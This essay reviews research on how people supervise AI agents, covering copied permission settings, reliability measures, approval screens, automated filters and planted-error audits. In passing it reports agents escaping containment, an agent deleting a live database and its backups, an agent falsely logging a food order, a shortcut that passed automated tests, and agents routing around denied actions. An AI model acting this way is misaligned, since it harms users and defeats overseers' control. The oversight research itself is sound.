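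Other AI models can take over some of the checking, but they may rate one another's work too highly. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом*, describes an experiment in which models graded one another's designs for new tests. Their grades were fairly close to human researchers' grades when the work came from a weaker model, but too high when it came from an equal or stronger one. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's work 0.2 points higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grading such designs is harder than spotting a dangerous command.

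### Illustration 1: rare failures

Suppose an agent fails badly in one task out of 500 on average, and failures are independent. A team that runs 100 tasks has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no bad failure.

If ten teams each run 100 tasks, about eight will see no bad failures. A newcomer who asks around will find that most teams are happy with the agent, and might count the eight clean records as separate confirmations that it is safe. But the ten teams' pooled records would cover 1,000 tasks, with an 86% chance of including at least one bad failure. The newcomer can be misled even if every team is careful and honest.

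Pooling records works only if teams notice failures. If they notice only one in five bad failures, the chance that the pooled record contains a bad failure drops from 86% to 33%.

### Illustration 2: the feedback loop

Suppose an agent consistently fails 2% of its tasks. At first its users check carefully and notice 80% of the failures, so they record a failure rate of 1.6%. Later they relax and notice only 20%, so the recorded rate drops to 0.4%. The agent still fails 20 times in 1,000 tasks, but its users now miss 16 of those failures instead of 4.

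The agent now appears four times as reliable. A manager who sees the figures might reasonably loosen its permissions further, which would lower the recorded failure rate again. But the record would look the same if users had kept noticing 80% of failures and the agent's true failure rate had fallen to 0.5%. The manager can't tell from the record alone whether the agent has improved or users are checking less.

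A team can get into this loop on its own. Copying makes it worse by spreading the false impression to teams that might otherwise have found the failures themselves. The loop has limits, because some missed failures are discovered later. Customers complain about wrong bookings, for instance, but a security flaw might stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

### Illustration 3: when a check is worth its cost

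As in the proposed experiment on supervision, a check is worth doing if the chance of failure, multiplied by the loss from that failure and by the chance that the check catches it, is greater than the cost of the check.

Suppose one action in 500 would cause a $5,000 loss, so the expected loss is $10 per action. In Anthropic's trial, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. At those rates, a human check would prevent an average of $1.36 in losses per action, and the automated check $8.90.

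If an engineer's time costs $90 an hour, $1.36 pays for 54 seconds. Reading a prompt usually takes less than that, so even a poor check can be worthwhile when a failure is expensive. If the failure cost only $50, the same check would be worth about a cent, or half a second of the engineer's time, and the team should switch it off.

Other teams' behaviour matters only as evidence about one of the quantities in the rule, and it is poor evidence about the size of the loss. A team that could lose $5,000 would be wrong to copy the settings of a team that could lose only $50, even if the agent is equally reliable for both.

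The rule leaves out two effects on the value of a check. A check also shows people how often the agent fails, which raises its value, but people sometimes reject actions that were fine, which lowers it.

### How reliable are agents now?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

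The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

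Agents succeed less often at the work that people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

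Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with METR's on the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's estimates as about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap could be because researchers sometimes hand over tasks that nobody could complete. But METR's tasks are also unusually self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do worse on messier work. Agents also struggle where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's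 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why half the time is not enough

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and the agent would fail half of them. It therefore doesn't mean that the agent can safely work alone for that long.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. If the log odds of success kept changing at the same rate with each doubling of task length, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, though this is a long extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks,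 and very short ones. Even a 99% success rate means one failure in 100 tasks, five times as many as in the first illustration.

Two teams can also have opposite experiences with tasks of similar length. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team whose work resembled the first group could honestly recommend the agent to a team for which it would fail every time.

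Completion rates also don't show how often agents do damage. An agent that gives up after an hour has failed but may have only wasted time, while one that finishes the job might pass an automatic test even if it deleted an unrelated file along the way. To use the rule in the third illustration, a team needs to know how often the agent does something harmful, which neither METR's horizons nor OpenAI's success rates measure.

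Some success rates also count tasks that people helped complete. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had required someone to intervene, as The Rundown AI pointed out. A team that read only the overall success rate could wrongly conclude that the agents didn't need supervision.

### Did copying cause known losses?

The deletion of PocketOS's database is the clearest loss. The agent could wipe a live database and its backups with one command, so it had broad permissions, whether or not anyone meant to grant them. But there is no known evidence that PocketOS gave Cursor this access because other companies had done so. The case also fits only part of the chain, because a 30-hour outage is impossible to miss. If anything, the publicity gave other teams a reason to tighten their permissions.

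The best evidence of social influence comes from the malicious skills for OpenClaw, which attackers promoted with inflated download counts. But it only covers which skills people installed, and doesn't show whether they gave OpenClaw full control of their computers because others had.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that groups of agents built by leading AI companies broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. This supports one step in the argument, since even an agent's makers can fail to notice what it is doing. But agents that break out of containment have exceeded their permissions, so the fault may lie in the barriers rather than in a decision to delegate. The summary also does not indicate that the companies had copied one another's controls.

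These cases show that agents with too much freedom can do serious harm and that the harm can go unnoticed, but they don't establish that copying was the cause. Investigators could find out more by asking where a team got its settings. The history of a shared settings file may show who loosened the permissions, when, and whether the new version matches another team's.

### Delegating too little

People can also keep control when they would do better to hand it over. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player offered a swap and the other two decided whether to accept it. Players kept their gains as a bonus, which averaged $4.50.

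Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. The same AI model powered all three, and players decided privately on each turn whether to use it.

| | Players who would choose it for another game | Group's gains, as a share of the maximum possible |
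|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% |
| No AI | 21% | 53.7% |

More than twice as many players preferred the Advisor as preferred the Delegate, but groups gained most when they had access to the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the AI proposed large, uneven trades that benefited both sides, and people with an Advisor often edited or ignored them. Players sent the Advisor's offers unchanged only 71% of the time. In this game, people reviewing the AI's offers seem to have changed or rejected good ones along with any bad ones.

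The evidence that delegation helps is suggestive at best. The Delegate's advantage over having no AI was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the no-AI figures came from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

It is also unclear whether players were wrong to prefer the Advisor. In games with a Delegate, people who never used it to make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did (21.8% of the maximum compared with 20.1%). Both groups gained more than players without AI, who averaged 17.9%. People chose whether to use the Delegate, so the two groups may have differed in skill. But a selfish player might sensibly have kept control and hoped that the others would delegate.

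The researchers deliberately didn't tell players how good the AI was, although it had outperformed people in simulations. Players who refused to delegate may therefore have been reacting sensibly to a lack of evidence. They also couldn't see what others chose, so the experiment doesn't show how social proof would have affected them. Seeing a high usage rate might have encouraged them to delegate, as it did in Judek's experiment. The worst result in a chip game is a smaller bonus, so players had much less reason for caution than a team with a live database.

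Outside the laboratory, people who wait to adopt a better agent can lose a lot of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to speed up a program that gives AI models extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and it measured what people lose by using an older model, not what they lose by supervising a newer one. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. People who use agents heavily may overestimate their value, but they clearly think they would lose a lot without them.

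Waiting to reduce supervision also has a drawback. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a serious accident less than once in 500 sessions, a team needs about 1,500 sessions without one. At 100 sessions a month, that takes 15 months. At their current rate, METR's time horizons would double about four times in that period, so the team would probably have replaced the agent before finishing the test.

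The team would also spend 250 hours answering prompts, if prompts take ten minutes per session as they do for the booking team. If the agent attempts a disastrous command once in 500 sessions, the team would face three such commands on average. Suppose each disaster wastes 180 hours of work. Engineers who caught 89% of the commands would save about 480 hours, well more than the 250 spent on prompts. Engineers who caught only 13.6% would save about 73 hours, less than a third of the time spent on prompts. Ten teams that pooled their sessions could collect the same evidence in about six weeks.

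## Can better information about others' experience correct trust?

Ten teams can pool their evidence only if each has gathered some and they share their results as well as their settings. Companies, online platforms and regulators can encourage both. Better information could help people who copy others in order to learn, but it won't change the behaviour of people who copy to earn a bonus or avoid blame.

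### Judging before looking

In the basic cascade model, later choices add no information because the teams making them have already seen the earlier ones. A simple fix is to have each team record its own verdict before opening the intranet page, and to show these verdicts on the page. Each verdict would then reflect a separate trial, and the majority of 21 would be wrong far less often than a cascade.

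The closest tests concern the AI's answer, not colleagues' choices. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, note that such methods can also make people reject correct answers more often. Someone who has committed to a verdict may defend it, and research on advice has long found that people give their own opinions too much weight. A recorded verdict also needs evidence, and an engineer who has never tried the agent would only be recording a guess.

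### Guinea pigs

A company can also ask some teams to run their trials and decide before seeing any other team's choice. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls these teams guinea pigs. The table applies the idea to the basic model, with trials that are 70% accurate and the remaining teams deciding in turn.

| Teams that decide independently first | Chance that later teams settle on the wrong choice |
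|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 2% |

This improvement leaves the guinea pigs worse off, because some of them would have done better by copying. Ten guinea pigs together make about three wrong choices on average, one more than the first ten teams would make if they decided in turn. A company with more than about 20 teams still makes fewer wrong choices overall. With 100 teams, the average number of wrong choices falls from 16 to 9.

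Having guinea pigs decide early may not be enough when the decision is whether to reduce supervision. In the earlier example with serious accidents and even starting odds, one good trial didn't justify delegating, so others would learn nothing from a guinea pig's settings. The company would need to collect the trial results rather than rely on the settings. It should also run the trials on disposable copies of its systems, so that an accident doesn't harm the guinea pigs.

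Vendors can use guinea pigs too. Sgroi explains some promotional activity as an attempt to overcome herding and increase sales. A vendor that gives a few teams free use of an agent may produce useful evidence, but it can also pick teams whose work suits the agent. A company that wants a fair test should choose the teams at random.

*Crowd Learning without Herding* considers a planner who sees everyone's choices and controls how much to reveal, so that people keep gathering their own evidence. The planner might say nothing until the answer is fairly clear, but people who understand this policy can draw conclusions from the silence. Withholding information about agents could also be dangerous. If a company knows that an agent has deleted a database, it should tell every team at once, even if some teams then stop experimenting.

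### Publishing results and failures

A list of teams that have adopted an agent would be more useful if it also recorded their results. For each team, it could give the number of sessions, the kind of work, the agent's version and permissions, the failures, and how much of the work someone had checked. Without that last figure, readers couldn't tell whether a team with no recorded failures had none or might have missed them because nobody checked.

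The timing of a published result also matters. Suppose a company has one test result as accurate as a single team's trial. If it publishes the result before anyone chooses, the chance of a wrong cascade stays at 16%, because the result only replaces evidence that an early team would have revealed. If it publishes the result just after a cascade has formed, the chance falls to 10%, because contrary evidence can then break the cascade. Companies therefore have good reason to keep testing an agent after most teams have adopted it.

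Incident databases collect failures from many companies, but a list of failures doesn't show how often an agent fails. An agent with ten accidents in a million sessions fails a hundred times less often than one with a single accident in a thousand sessions, yet it has ten times as many entries.

Agents that people examine closely may also look worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and lists known incidents or security concerns for eight. One of these was Claude Code, the only agent with public information on all eight safety topics covered. Moonshot AI's agent had information on just one topic and was not among the eight with known incidents or concerns, either because it was safe or perhaps because few people had examined it.

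Evidence from other markets suggests that publishing outcomes can work. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which prominently displayed hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led customers to choose the better ones. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients' choices, but they encouraged risk selection, in which providers avoid patients likely to worsen their results. If teams' failure rates were published, they might likewise leave their hardest jobs out of the log.

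### When second opinions reduce trust

Colleagues can also give an opinion on a particular AI answer. Lu and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for each review and was right about 15 of them.

In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's suggestion alone or the suggestion with an answer from another person, who had answered without seeing it. These peers agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

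In all three groups, second opinions made people accept fewer wrong suggestions (over-reliance) and reject more right ones (under-reliance). The share of correct decisions did not change significantly. With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Over 20 reviews, that prevents 0.6 mistakes but adds 0.9, because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

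If those effects stayed the same for other AIs, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a command that might delete a database, but not of a suggested variable name.

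The peers who most often disagreed with the AI reduced over-reliance the most. But their rates of agreement imply that they were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They contradicted the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews and were wrong on 10 of those. If over-reliance were the only measure, the least accurate peers would have seemed the most helpful.

Participants may not have considered either opinion carefully. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review, although each review was about 290 words. An engineer with a live database at risk might make better use of a colleague's advice.

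In the second experiment, with 516 people, some of the second opinions were labeled as coming from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions made significantly fewer correct decisions than people who saw only the first AI's suggestion.

In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, those outside the control group could request a second opinion. Under-reliance still rose among them. The 31 people who requested at least one opinion from the peers who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is promising but weak evidence, since the group was small and its members chose to ask. They were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%), so people may often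 fail to notice when they need help.

### Making careful checking visible

If people check AI output less when their colleagues seem not to check it, seeing colleagues check might lead them to check more. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulated both possibilities. Checking collapsed when simulated people could see others using AI output unchecked. When checking was highly visible, it spread until nearly everyone did it. Weakening the influence of unchecked use brought only a partial recovery. The simulation assumes that people copy how others check, so it can't show whether they do. It also keeps the AI's quality constant.

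No known experiment has tested whether people check AI output more after learning that most of their colleagues do. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people received warnings about possible problems while they used AI. Participants reported checking important or questionable claims more often, but they continued most logged interactions without explicitly responding to the warning. Direct scrutiny did not increase significantly across participants.

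More checking may not mean better checking, either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but the chatbot's answer still influenced many of them, and people who visited more outside sources weren't more accurate. A company that praises visible checking could get more checking without more accuracy. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a June 2026 review that separates doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. Most of the studies it covered measured only reliance. A company could measure those steps by planting errors, as in Anthropic's trial, if it also counted how many of them people corrected.

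A message can encourage people to check an agent's work without telling them to distrust it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check chatbots out of routine, however much they trust them. An engineer could trust an agent and still read every command that affects live data, just as a colleague would review the engineer's own code.

A warning that users approve 97% of permission prompts could backfire, because readers may conclude that approving nearly everything is normal. A company could instead mention that 60% of respondents to Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey blocked agents from making unapproved changes. It shouldn't claim that most of its staff check carefully unless that is true, since employees can see what their colleagues do.

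### Asking for evidence on popular posts

Online platforms could ask for evidence before a claim about an agent spreads too far. Shi and DiFranzo propose three ways to do this but tested none of them. Once a post became popular enough, the platform could ask its author to add a source or label the claim as speculation. It could show a badge stating whether anyone had requested or linked to evidence. It could also move unanswered requests for evidence near the top of the discussion, where latecomers would see them.

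These prompts might make weak claims look stronger. Sohn et al. (2025) cite research showing that a citation can increase trust even when it is irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support its answers. An "evidence linked" badge could have the same effect if any link qualified for it. A trial of the badge should therefore have someone read the links instead of counting them with a word search.

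People may also ignore the prompts. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study in which highlighting parts of an AI's code based on the probability the AI had assigned them did not change programmers' behaviour.

### Labels in a market with bad systems

Suppliers usually know more about their agents than customers do. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay enough for the good ones, and the sellers of good products may leave the market. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

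Erlei and colleagues built a small market of this kind to test whether disclosure helps. Their 330 participants each faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed signs of cancer. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

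Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which exposed two thirds of the bad systems, but the other third scored as well as the good ones. Another 30 people, all in the market with nine bad systems, also saw a data quality rating that identified the good system with certainty.

In the table, the middle columns follow from the design, and the last column gives the measured benefit of showing accuracy scores.

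| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy if choosing any system at random | Accuracy if choosing a high-scoring system at random | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they delegated. With six bad systems, the scores made delegating a better option than deciding alone, yet people delegated no more often than they did without the scores. With nine bad systems, delegating was a poor option even with the scores, but people still delegated in about a third of decisions.

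People who could identify the good system almost never chose a bad one. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always delegated. They may have been overconfident or preferred to stay in control. Better information therefore improved their choice of system much more than their judgement of how much to delegate.

The benefit would probably be smaller in a real market. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it helps an unusual amount. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, while users of agents often don't. Participants weren't shown other people's choices, so the experiment can't show whether an accuracy score would outweigh a popular agent's reputation.

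### Independent testing and certificates

In theory, suppliers would disclose quality voluntarily if disclosure were free and buyers could verify it. The best supplier would gain by disclosing, then the next best, until only the worst stayed silent. In practice, suppliers can publish flattering results and leave out the rest.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in their index and no information about third-party testing for 23. Capability test results were public for nine agents. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had public safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website. Developers may have done more testing than they published, since the index relies on public information and only four companies gave substantive comments. But when most developers publish no safety results, buyers can't treat missing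 results as a sign that an agent is unusually bad.

Certificates were more common, with only five of the 30 agents lacking any documented compliance standard. Many of these standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, deal with how a company manages and protects information, so meeting them doesn't show how often its agent makes mistakes. HubSpot, which sells business software, lists several for its Breeze agents. It also reports that an outside company tested their security, but doesn't give the methods or results. A customer could easily take these certificates as evidence that the agents are reliable.

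A more useful certificate would give an upper limit on how often the agent does serious harm, for a stated version, kind of task and set of permissions. An independent tester could run thousands of sessions at once on disposable systems, while the booking team would need years to collect as many. But the tester can't cover every setup. Staufer and colleagues point out that one company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the settings, so a test of the vendor's defaults may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves once a customer has connected it to its own database.

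If a certificate is wrong, every customer who trusts it starts with the same error, as they would if they trusted a vendor's false claim. Publishing the full test results would let a second evaluator look for the mistake.

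## Which ways of checking agents keep people in charge?

The booking team still has to supervise its agent even if the agent has a certificate. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways to supervise an agent: steering it before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. The report, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents carry out routine analyses.

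Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know what an agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, builders put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping users understand the agent's work. Without that understanding, users may not know when to pause the agent.

### Before, during and after the work

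Auditing an agent's steps can catch mistakes even when its answer is correct. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

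People who check agents by reading their messages have a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading the messages, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

A clearer display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. In an earlier test by the same researchers, an agent logged that it had added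 three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. Auditors therefore need records from the software that carries out the actions, as well as the agent's own description.

Monitoring is even harder because people have to understand the same information before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that reveal particular failures. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. Someone glancing at the plot would notice a gross error, but not a mistake that shifts every label by one video frame. The scientists examined the agents' work after each run instead of watching continuously, so the example is weak evidence about live monitoring.

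Steering includes setting limits, such as which folders an agent can open, and giving it guidance. Limits work even when nobody is watching. Guidance takes effort, and people have to foresee what could go wrong. The agent guesses if they write too little, but spelling out every step uses up much of the time they hoped to save.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders explain what each control does and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They advise organisations that deploy agents to get access to vendors' logs before an incident, and to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise, users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The fieldwork shows how checks can fail, which supports these recommendations, but it doesn't test whether following them would help.

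### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they think about a problem before accepting an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

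| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid less than half of the damage that the AI's wrong suggestions caused, and it raised overall accuracy by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have added about 5 points overall. The shortfall suggests that forcing may have made people less accurate when the AI was right.

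Later tests are no more encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce how much the AI biased psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to supervising agents, in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before the review, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both and some about neither.

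According to the study's abstract, the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered them over-relied significantly less than only one other group, those who got the "what if" questions. They did not over-rely significantly less than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions, which contradicts the unadjusted results. So it is unclear whether the questions helped.

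The strictest form of forcing would defeat the purpose of a coding agent, because an engineer would have to work out each command before seeing the agent's version. A lighter form might be practical, in which the engineer could write down before each job which files and systems the agent should need to touch, then look closely at anything else it tries to change. This would take a minute per job rather than per command, but it needs testing.

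### Responding to a person's trust

A forced pause wastes the time of someone who is already sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed the AI's behaviour according to how much each person trusted it. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions. For each of 30 problems, each participant chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, chose again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

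Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. In response, the researchers gave doctors reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

This helped in several experiments, including one in which a real language model assisted 30 people per group with the science questions. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of its correct answers instead of 65%, and when trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. These figures cover only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Giving the explanations every time was generally less useful. A ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message claiming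 that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

Doing the same with an agent would be difficult. Few engineers would rate their trust after every action, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's interactions instead, their best estimate correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51). The experiments also relied on immediate feedback about every answer, and the method responds to high trust even if the AI has earned it. A company could also abuse the trust estimates by requesting risky permissions when its users were most trusting. The researchers recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

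### Saving attention for the actions that matter

All these methods take time, so a team has to limit how many decisions it sends to people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The booking team might use it like this:

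| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little damage** | Allow: edit a file in a test copy | Allow within limits: message a colleague |
| **Serious damage** | Ask at first, then rely on automated checks: release code that the team can quickly roll back | Always ask, or forbid: delete live customer data |

People seem to care a lot about whether they can undo an action. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants cared more about approving an email before an agent sent it than about approving the agent's choice of file in a higher-stakes task. They could check the file before using it, but couldn't take back the email once it was sent.

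Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the command. A backup that PocketOS's agent couldn't reach would have made its command much less dangerous, even if nobody was reading the prompts.

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

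| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The best screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the simplest one, which would add 17 minutes to a session with 60 prompts but less than a minute and a half to one with five. Better screens are therefore much more practical once a team has removed routine prompts. They may work less well in real use, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are unsafe.

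Automated checks can do much of the work of choosing which actions people review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval when a step would leave it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer judged all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when an automated filter passed on only 64% of the actions, even though the filter let some dangerous ones run unreviewed. The result follows from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, not from observing people, but it shows how an imperfect filter could still make a system safer.

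People who review only the actions a filter flags never see the violations it misses. For example, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built missed 13 of 120 violations. A team should therefore also audit a random sample of the actions its filter allowed. It should also check what an agent does after a user denies an action, because the agent may find another way to do it, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

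### Planting errors

An approval log doesn't show whether anyone read the requests. A company can find out by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its trial, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Reviewers' confidence ratings won't give the same information. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The defects passed the automated tests, but participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. The programmers caught 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

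An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the pattern is real, planted errors might have to appear regularly to keep reviewers alert.

Planted errors can also help a team interpret its failure records:

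true failure rate ≈ recorded failure rate / share of planted errors caught

In the earlier feedback loop example, the manager could use planted errors to find out whether the agent had improved or its users were checking less.

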